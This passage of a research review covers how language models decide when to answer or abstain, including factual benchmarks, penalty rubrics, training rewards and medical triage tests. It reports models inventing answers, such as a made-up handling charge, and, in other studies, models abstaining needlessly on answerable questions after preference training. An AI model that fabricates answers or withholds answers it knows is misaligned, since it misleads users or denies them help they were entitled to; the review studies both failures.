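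Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They altered competition math problems to make them unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so on 17% to 54% of the problems. In some failures the model invented an answer, in one case by making up a handling charge to complete a sum. In others it repeated the same doubt ("maybe the problem lacks sufficient information") until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

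The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts partway and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had repeated itself without reaching an answer, it now abstained correctly. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models usually gave the right reason. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the flaw in the problem but fail to act on it.

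Neither test fully supports that conclusion, because a model stopped halfway through a solvable problem might also say "I don't know", and asking a model to explain why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is. Better evidence comes from small classifiers that read the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of these classifiers could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

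Liu and colleagues used this signal to build a program that monitors a model's internal activity during reasoning and steers it toward abstaining when the problem seems unsolvable. For Qwen3-14B, abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 67% to 65%. The model gave the correct reason on 69% of the unsolvable problems, so about one in nine of its correct abstentions came with a wrong reason. The results fit the explanation that these models contain usable information about missing facts but are biased toward answering. It is less certain that this holds for much larger models, or for questions less artificial than altered math problems.

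### Factual tests that penalize errors

AA-Omniscience covers the other case, questions that have an answer the model may not know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it in 2025 with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, including health, law and software. The models cannot look anything up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) prompt them to answer only when confident and tell them that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only a reply that gives no answer counts as not attempted. So "Probably 24.8, but I'm not sure" would count as an answer here, while AbstentionBench's judge might call it an abstention.

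If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four groups, then

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)
hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The net score is the payoff rule with L = 1, multiplied by 100. Partially correct answers score zero. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model did not get right that it answered wrongly. Unlike selective risk, its denominator includes abstentions and excludes right answers.

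Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. In the November 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, a different model leads on each measure:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
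|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | under 50% | about 2% or more | 4% | 46 or less |

(The shares of wrong answers, Fable's hallucination rate and the two Gemini accuracies follow from the published figures and the formulas. Argon's net score is not in the top three, which limits how high its accuracy can be.)

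Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but Carbon makes far fewer errors and so has the better net score. Fewer than a quarter of Fable's answers are wrong, even though its hallucination rate is 69%.

A net score with L = 1 is lenient for high-stakes advice. If the models gave the same replies whatever the penalty, Fable would outscore Carbon only for L below about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.35. With L = 9, Carbon would earn about 18 points per hundred questions and Fable would lose 130. Argon might then outscore both, depending on its exact accuracy.

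The best models have improved quickly. On the original questions, the highest net score rose from 4.8 at launch, for Claude 4.1 Opus, to 44 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra. At launch, a program that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36. The measures also ranked models differently at launch. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. The formula gives net scores of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, so Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked higher even though it answered less than half as many questions correctly.

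The hallucination rate is easy to misread by itself because needless abstention lowers it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it also withheld 20 of its right answers, the rate would fall to 33%, although it would make just as many errors. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, in the September 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. A model can reach such a rate by abstaining on nearly every question it would get wrong and on many it would get right.

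This affects the company's overall ranking of models, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For a model with Fable 5.1's results, replacing an abstention with a right answer would barely change the weighted sum, because accuracy would rise but the hallucination rate would also rise as its denominator shrank. The net score avoids this flaw because every additional right answer raises it.

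Mistakes in the answer key matter more when wrong answers are penalized. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point instead of gaining one. Mistakes in the key on 1% of the questions could therefore lower a net score by 2 points, which is the gap between Claude Opus 5.5, in second place with 48, and Fable 5.1. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer (L = 9), the same mistakes could lower the score by 10 points.

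## Whether models abstain more when told that errors cost more

A model can respond to a penalty for wrong answers only if its training included one or its instructions mention it. Most benchmarks provide neither, and researchers disagree about how much mentioning a penalty helps.

### Why accuracy scoring makes guessing the best policy

Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because at least one possible reply always has some chance of being right, however unsure the model is. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries.

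*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a reply containing made-up facts could earn 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so benchmarks that reward guessing can lead them to train models that guess. OpenAI argues in a blog post of the same title that adding a few tests of uncertainty won't help much while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

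Models will always face some questions they can only guess at, because their first stage of training, on large amounts of text, leaves gaps in their knowledge. Kalai and colleagues show that in a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training has to teach the model to abstain on the ones it would get wrong.

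The proof identifies the incentive to guess but doesn't show how much of the guessing it causes. Developers can resist this incentive, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5-mini, which abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions without being told to.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. If wrong answers lose no marks, the rubric includes an instruction to make a best guess. Otherwise it lists the credit for abstaining, for example 75% of the marks.

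With a rubric calling for a best guess, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. That raised its accuracy above that of o4-mini, which had been more accurate without the rubric.

In the main experiment, four leading models of the time answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without the rubric, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The researchers also tested a consistency check in which the model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. When the rubric set no penalty for wrong answers, the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

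| Model | Consistency check | L = 0, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | no | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | no | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | yes | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
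| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the rubric, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. This is partly because the check no longer abstained when the penalty was zero (L = 0), so its gains there come from a different procedure.

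Stating a penalty of 1 also raised every model's score when there was no check. The check alone helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 more than the rubric alone did. For the other two models, the check and the rubric helped about equally.

The table's figures imply that if the penalty L had been 3 and the models had not been told it, their scores without the check would have been about −0.1 for Gemini, −0.8 for GPT-5, −0.9 for Grok and −0.5 for Claude. At L = 9 they would have ranged from −1.8 to −3.7. When the penalty was stated, the models usually abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the check all four still had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have done better by never answering.

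Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. Someone asking about a blood thinner won't specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. The experiment tests whether models can adjust to a stated penalty, so it is most relevant to companies that can include one in their chatbot's standing instructions. It doesn't test whether models can work out the stakes for themselves, which was the harder task in *UtilityBench*.

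### Penalties that barely changed behavior

Instructions to abstain don't always work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, from January 2026, reports a more systematic failure. In its test, RiskEval, ten models were told that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost L points, with L between 0.1 and 100. They were also asked for their confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school math). As L rose, the models went on answering almost everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Also telling them to use that confidence to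 decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the threshold L/(1 + L) to the stated confidence. The table's payoffs are scaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, L of 10 or more: own decisions | Threshold applied | GPQA Diamond, all penalties: own decisions | Threshold applied |
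|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.156 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.281 | 0.314 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.366 | 0.386 |

The large gains on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of how well the models judge their own answers. GPT-5-nano's average confidence there was 0.51, and a penalty of 10 requires confidence of 0.91 to answer, so the threshold probably withheld nearly all its answers. Its payoff of −0.004 is almost the same as that of a program that never answers. Gemini 3 Flash, whose average confidence was 0.89, still gave many wrong answers. The GPQA results are more informative because the payoffs are positive, which a system that always abstained could not achieve. The threshold helped all three models on GPQA, though it helped Gemini only slightly.

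*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous conference submission, found that three models from 2024 responded weakly to penalties. At L = 8, where a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.89, they abstained on 5% to 22% of GPQA questions. When right answers earned nothing and wrong ones lost a point, answering could only lower their scores, but they still answered at least 58% of the questions.

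The same models handled a pure gamble well. When they were offered four boxes, one with a prize, and opening a box had a negative expected payoff, they declined in at least 93% of cases. They worked out the expected payoff in 95 of 100 sampled replies about boxes, but in only 4 of 100 about science questions. In one of the other 96 science replies, a model was 95% confident and faced a penalty of 8 points, but judged that the possible loss outweighed the gain. With a 95% chance of gaining 1 point and a 5% chance of losing 8, answering would have earned 0.55 points on average.

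The models could therefore do the arithmetic but seldom applied it while working on a question. Splitting the task into three separate calls, for the answer, the confidence and the decision, raised the average score of six models from −0.57 to −0.16 on medical exam questions at L = 8. Asking for the same three steps in a single prompt did not help. Even with separate calls, only two of the six models scored above zero on these questions.

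### What could explain the difference

Kalai and colleagues told models how much credit they would get for abstaining, while RiskEval told them the penalty for a wrong answer. An abstention credit of 75% is also the minimum confidence at which a model should answer, but a model given a penalty of L = 10 has to work out that this minimum is 91%.

An experiment in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this wording matters. The researchers told GPT-5 mini about different payoffs and asked it questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and things. Whenever it abstained, they made it guess, which showed whether it had been right to abstain.

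| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold these imply | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | none (never answer) | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Making the penalty a hundred times larger had no visible effect, although it should have made the model abstain on nearly everything. Making the reward for abstaining a hundred times larger made the model abstain much more, but it still answered some questions. It should have answered none, because abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1. In neither case was the model choosing the option with the highest expected score. It seems to have treated the larger reward as general encouragement to abstain.

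Kalai and colleagues ran a small comparison in which the rubric stated the penalty instead of the credit, and performance seemed similar, so wording is probably not the whole explanation. Stating the confidence threshold itself is not always enough either. Terven and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to answer trivia questions only when its confidence was above 0.65 or 0.85. Before any further training, it answered 79.4% of the questions and got 42.9% of those wrong.

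The models differed too. Kalai and colleagues used each company's strongest or nearly strongest model in their main experiment, while RiskEval used mostly smaller or cheaper ones. However, GPT-5-mini appears in both. Its behavior changed drastically on SimpleQA when a rubric called for guessing, but it hardly responded to penalties in RiskEval. Kalai and colleagues did not report how it behaved under a high penalty, so it may be easier to prompt this model to guess than to abstain.

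The type of question may also matter. A model may detect that it can't recall an obscure date, but on a hard physics problem it can produce a plausible derivation without detecting any error. RiskEval also asked for the model's "best answer" and its confidence in the same reply, which may have made the model more likely to answer. The improvement from using separate calls fits that explanation.

An experiment that gave the same models the same questions and changed only one of these features at a time would help settle the matter. Until then, having the system around a model apply the threshold is safer than relying on the model to respond to a stated penalty. The system would still need a confidence score that helps predict whether the answer is right.

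### Does confidence drive the decision to abstain?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects when it abstains or only predicts it. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Shifting the activity associated with confidence changed how often the model abstained, so confidence, or something closely tied to it, can influence whether a model answers.

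In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026), Kumaran found that models' stated confidence was a better predictor of whether they abstained than of whether their answers were right. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence before they knew that abstaining would be an option. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting correctness. Confidence taken from the probabilities of the answer options predicted both about equally well.

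Confidence can be expected to predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, its confidence will predict its abstentions perfectly, but confidence can be well calibrated without perfectly predicting which answers are right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. If the remainder were additional evidence about correctness, it should have predicted both abstention and correctness. In the four models that did not reason before answering, it still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

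This argument assumes that option probabilities capture nearly all of a model's evidence about its answer. The assumption is less plausible for reasoning models, for which stated confidence was the better predictor of correctness in four of seven comparisons. The gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness was similar in size across both kinds of model, but its cause is less clear in reasoning models.

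Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered and before any mention of abstaining. From this activity, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering the model along a direction linked to low stated confidence, and unrelated to the option probabilities, made it abstain more often. The model seems to form something like a readiness to keep its answer, which influences both its stated confidence and whether it later abstains.

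A model that states high confidence in a wrong dose will usually also give that dose instead of abstaining, so its stated confidence is not an independent check on its decision to answer. The probabilities it assigns to the answer options, or a separately trained judge, might provide a better check.

These findings are compatible with RiskEval's, because a model's confidence can determine which questions it abstains on while the cut-off it applies stays about the same whatever the penalty. The models were also not very good at choosing which questions to abstain on. In Kumaran's main experiments, they abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but by only 3 to 26 percentage points.

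### Prompts that add principles

Zong and colleagues wrote a prompt, I-CALM, in which they asked for a confidence score, announced payoffs and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. The payoffs were 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining.

The table compares this prompt with simpler methods for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last two columns apply the payoff rule to the published results.

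| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Payoff per 100 questions, L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 97.0% | 53.3% | −6 | −110 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 16 | 3 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 16 | −24 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 20 | −16 |

All three methods were far better than no instruction. With I-CALM, the model answered almost twice as many questions as it did with simple permission to abstain, but for a user with L = 3, only simple permission did better than never answering. I-CALM's announced payoffs imply a threshold of 0.70, yet fewer than 65% of the answers shown were right. Applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence, set so that it answered the same share of questions as with I-CALM, led to fewer errors.

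I-CALM did better with other models. Zong and colleagues score how well a model chooses when to abstain as the share of wrong answers it withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. They report that I-CALM improves this score by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative at the same coverage. But that average combines a fall of 8% for GPT-5 mini with rises of 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% for Llama 3 8B, the oldest of the three. When the Llama model was given permission to say "I don't know", it answered only 0.2% of the questions, which made the permission useless.

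Each element of the prompt helped GPT-5 mini. With the full prompt, the model answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. When the prompt did not ask for a confidence score, the model answered only 25% and withheld many correct answers. The principles also helped in most of the other combinations of model and question set. A company could easily add such a prompt, but would still need to measure the error rate before relying on it.

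### Rewarding good abstention in training

Training can build the penalty into the model, so that nobody has to state it. One approach rewards accurate confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, mentioned earlier, combines a reward for right answers with the Brier score. If the model earns 1 for a right answer and loses (s − 1)² when right or s² when wrong, its expected reward is

p − (s − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (s − p)².

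The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting s = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right. A reward based on the Brier score alone does not create this incentive, as explained earlier. But p² is never negative, so this reward does not train a model to abstain. It trains a confidence score, and the system must still apply a threshold to that score.

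A three-way reward teaches abstention directly by rewarding right answers, wrong answers and abstaining differently. In an early experiment by Terven and colleagues, this worked much better than rewarding accuracy alone. They trained three models with each reward and tested them at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80, on trivia questions and questions people had typed into a search engine, using a score on which always abstaining would earn 0.

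| Model | Trivia, accuracy reward | Trivia, three-way reward | Search questions, accuracy reward | Search questions, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.136 | −0.004 | −0.186 | −0.004 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.371 | −0.034 | −0.498 | −0.043 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.133 | +0.034 | −0.347 | −0.037 |

These results support Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, since models trained only for accuracy scored far worse once errors were penalized. However, only one of the six results with the three-way reward is above zero, and a model that has learned to abstain on almost everything can score just below zero.

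The October 2026 study tested whether training could also teach a model to follow a stated threshold. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in its prompts and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. In one version, the reward used the threshold in the prompt. In the other, the prompts varied in the same way but the reward always used 0.75. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on trivia by 2.0 points in the first version and 2.2 points in the second. The drop should have been larger in the first version if the model had learned to act on the stated threshold.

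The first version's average payoff was 0.036 higher, but it was ahead in only two of three training runs, and the 99% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.022 to 0.084. The results were just as inconclusive for the two other changes tested, which were comparing more sampled replies at once and training on each question at several thresholds.

Part of the problem may be how this kind of reinforcement learning works. The model writes several replies to each question, and training favors the replies that score higher than the others. Suppose six of eight replies are right, two are wrong, and none abstains. At a threshold of 0.65, a right reply scores 0.35 and a wrong one scores -0.65. At 0.85, they score 0.15 and -0.85. In both cases a right reply scores 1 point more than a wrong one, so the model learns the same thing. The threshold affects training only on questions where some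 replies abstain and others answer.

This could also help explain why TruthRL, the method Zhang and colleagues examined, produced nearly the same coverage whatever reward it gave for abstaining, since a model that never abstains on a question never receives that reward.

Training improved the model's response to the same prompts. On trivia, the best version raised the payoff from −0.141 to 0.009, which is barely better than never answering. The separately trained judge described earlier reached 0.042 and took about 40 minutes per training run, compared with two hours for each reinforcement learning run.

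On the search questions, training raised the payoff by more, from −0.279 to −0.023, but the model would still have done better by never answering. It answered 10.0% of the questions and got 48.5% of those wrong. The judge answered 9.5% and got 43.0% wrong, for a payoff of −0.012. Some of those errors were correct answers whose form the automatic grading did not recognize. After a person corrected a sample of the grades, the judge's payoff rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than always abstaining.

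## Abstention in medical advice

Someone asks a chatbot whether their chest pain can wait until morning. False reassurance could kill them if the cause is a heart attack, while a needless trip to the emergency department for a strained muscle would mean a lost night's sleep and perhaps a large bill. If the chatbot gives no answer, some people will phone a nurse and others will go to bed without seeking help.

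### Two thresholds for one question

The table gives invented costs for each reply, in points.

| Reply | Pain is dangerous | Pain is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "It can wait" | 28 | 0 |
| "Go now" | 0 | 4 |
| No answer | 9 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the pain is dangerous. The average loss is 28q for "It can wait", 4(1 − q) for "Go now" and 9q + (1 − q), or 1 + 8q, for abstaining. "It can wait" has the lowest average loss when q is below 5%, "Go now" when q is above 25%, and abstaining when q is between 5% and 25%.

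The two pieces of advice therefore have different answer thresholds. Compared with no answer, "It can wait" gains 1 point when right and loses 19 when wrong, so L is 19 and the threshold is 0.95. "Go now" gains 9 points when right and loses 3 when wrong, so L is one third and the threshold is 0.25. If q is 30%, "Go now" is the best reply even though it is wrong 70% of the time. A chatbot with a single threshold of 0.90 would withhold "Go now" in that case, yet it would tell someone with a 10% chance of a dangerous cause to wait.

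Abstaining is worthwhile only if something useful tends to happen next. The 9-point loss assigned to abstaining assumes that many people with dangerous pain get help anyway. If more of them went to bed instead and the loss rose above 21 points, one of the two answers would be better than abstaining at every value of q.

The seven-to-one ratio between the two errors comes from *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark by Cortico Health Technologies, which makes clinical software. The company derived the ratio from triage research, where the accepted error rates are about 5% for serious cases rated too low in urgency and 35% for minor cases rated too high. The ratio reflects how often health services tolerate each error, which may differ from how much harm each error does.

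In MedSafe-Dx, a model reads the symptoms and history of a synthetic patient visiting a family doctor. It must decide whether to flag a dangerous condition that needs more than routine care, and it cannot ask questions or abstain. Twenty models each assessed 900 patients, including these four:

| Model | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 73.5 |
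| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% | 60.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% | −116.6 |

(A perfect model scores 100. A program that flags the same heart condition in every patient scores 0.)

Haiku does far worse than GPT-5.2 when a miss counts seven times as much as a needless alarm, though it would look better if the two errors counted equally. The leading models make many more needless alarms than misses, which is the right direction to err in under that weighting. They may do worse on real patients, because the company set aside cases that it could not label reliably, and in an audit the models' answers were unsafe nearly twice as often on those cases (27.0% against 14.8%). AI reviewers, including some of the ranked models, also supplied the judgments used to check the labels.

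### Exam questions with a fact removed

Most research on medical abstention uses exam questions instead of patients' questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark built from 1,007 questions in MedQA and 1,000 in AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question appears in its original form and in a form from which GPT-4.1-mini removed the fact most needed to answer it. Both forms come with and without an option to abstain, which makes four versions of each question.

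The researchers measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers in place of a single one. They used 30% of the questions to find a cut-off that the model's probability for the right option exceeded 90% of the time. On the remaining questions, they kept every option above the cut-off, so the set should contain the right answer about 90% of the time. A set with one option indicates confidence, and a larger set indicates doubt. (They also used a second method, which adds up the probabilities of the options from the most likely downward.)

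Adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets more than removing the key fact did. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the option makes models more uncertain, but an extra option can also enlarge a set simply by being in it. On AMBOSS with step-by-step reasoning, the average set grew from 5.71 options to 6.71 for both GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. The sets apparently held every available option both with and without the option to abstain, so the increase doesn't show whether the models became more uncertain.

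The probabilities may also be unreliable for the commercial models. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 got 76.4% of the AMBOSS questions right, and its sets averaged 2.4 options. With reasoning, it got 82.4% right, but its sets averaged 5.1 options. A more accurate model would not normally need twice as many options to cover the right answer.

The models' abstention rates are easier to interpret. The table gives these rates on AMBOSS without step-by-step reasoning. Half the tests included four worked examples in the prompt.

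| Model | Complete question | Fact removed | Complete, with examples | Fact removed, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.3% | 21.1% | 9.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 45.4% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36.6% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 30.0% |

None of the four GPT models in the study abstained on any AMBOSS question, even when the key fact was missing. Among the open models, removing the fact raised abstention by only a few points, and for Qwen3-0.6B it made no difference. Larger models did not abstain more reliably than smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning had little effect, and turning on the Qwen models' thinking mode slightly lowered their abstention rates.

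Machcha and colleagues also report that worked examples made a negligible difference overall, although the table shows large increases for some models when a fact was missing. Those models may have copied the examples rather than noticed the missing fact. About a quarter of the examples available for the altered questions had "abstain" as the right answer, while none of the examples for the complete questions did.

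Abstaining did prevent some errors. Without the option to abstain, Qwen2.5-7B got 54.6% of the complete questions wrong. With the option and no examples, it abstained on 36.7% and still got 45.8% of the rest wrong.

The instructions discouraged abstaining by telling the model that exactly one option was correct and asking it to make its "best effort" to select it. The scoring also counted the original answer as correct after the fact was removed, so abstaining could only lower accuracy. An abstention rate of 0% under these conditions does not show what the GPT models would do if a hospital told them to abstain when facts were missing.

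Removing the key fact also didn't always make the question impossible to answer. Annotators reviewed 49 altered questions and judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of them. Qwen models abstained on five of those 38 (13%) and on two of the other 11 (18%). Machcha and colleagues report this as a precision of 71% and a recall of 13%, and conclude that the model rarely abstains needlessly. But abstaining on questions at random would give a precision of about 78%. With only seven abstentions, the result is not evidence that the models could tell when to abstain.

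### Removing the right answer, and then the question

For MedQAbstain, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, 2026) took standard medical exam questions, deleted the correct option and added "I abstain", but left the facts in each question unchanged. They also described the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences, which gave the models more reason to abstain than in MedAbstain. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

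Guessing the answer to a hidden question can make sense in an exam. *ReMedQA* (2026), from the same group, found that some models chose the correct option more than half the time without seeing the question, because the options contain clues. But MedQAbstain presented the choice as a clinical decision, and a model that answers without any facts about the patient has ignored that framing.

Newer models still answer too often when the right option is missing. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested eleven models on question sets from several subjects. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of false answers on every set, but it still answered 54% of the medical questions that had no right option, compared with 17% to 38% on the other five sets. The Qwen models answered at least 90% of such questions on every set. The rates depended on how the test let a model decline, so one figure cannot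 represent a model's general willingness to abstain.

Preference for a format can instead make a model abstain too often. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added the option "Cannot be determined" to questions that all had a correct answer. A small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, chose it on 7.1% of science questions. After one type of preference training, a version of the same model chose it on 86.5%, and its accuracy fell by 49 percentage points. If none of the questions had had an answer, that version would have appeared suitably cautious. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), naming a reply for abstaining raised average abstention from 20% to 91%, while raising the stated confidence threshold hardly changed it.

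Medical tests could adopt the design of *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a paper on another subject, which would expose a model that abstains by habit. Each question appears once with its correct option and once with a wrong option in its place, and the model may abstain both times. This measures needless abstentions in the first version and false answers in the second.

### What a patient needs from an abstention

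Even a balanced exam would leave out much of the chest-pain problem. Suppose a model gives acid reflux a 40% chance, a heart attack 30% and a strained muscle 30%. It can't be very confident in any diagnosis, so it should abstain on an exam that asks for the cause. But the person with the pain mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital. A 30% chance of a heart attack is above the 25% threshold for "Go now", so the model can abstain from a diagnosis and still firmly advise the person to go.

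Patients also leave out facts, describe symptoms in their own words and may misunderstand the reply. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues in which models identified the patient's condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone, but people who consulted them did no better than a control group. An exam score does not measure what the user tells the model or does afterward.

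Clinicians have different needs because they can often use a list of possible causes without a single answer, and they can order tests that the model cannot. An automatic system that grades medical answers needs to abstain in another way, by sending doubtful grades to a physician. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians abstained from grading more often as the questions got harder. The models used the option to abstain differently, and only some showed a similar pattern. Even a matching pattern would not show whether the models abstained on the grades they were most likely to get wrong.

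### Asking for facts or handing over

In the chest-pain example, abstaining is best when q is 15%, with an expected loss of 2.2 points. Asking a question first might reduce that loss. Suppose that asking whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw splits such people into two equal groups, one with a 27% chance of danger and the other with a 3% chance. Telling the first group to go and the second to wait gives an average loss of 1.88 points, so the question is worth asking if the delay adds less than 0.32 points. Pauker and Kassirer's treatment thresholds are based on the same reasoning when a doctor can order a test.

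A benchmark that offers only "answer" and "abstain" cannot distinguish a request for missing information from a decision to hand the patient to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) let models give a diagnosis, ask a question or defer to a clinician. It tested them on 50 synthetic patients with 49 different conditions, presenting each patient with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of their information, for a total of 200 situations. The models were not told how much was hidden. A model that chose to ask picked one question from a list, received the patient's true answer, and then had to give a diagnosis or defer.

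Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen usually asked for more information. Gemini was quick to diagnose, and did so 92% of the time once it had three-quarters of the information. GPT deferred more often than Gemini. Qwen asked for more information half the time even when it already had all of it, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

Yang and Wu then compared Qwen's three-way choices with its choices in a two-way test on the same situations.

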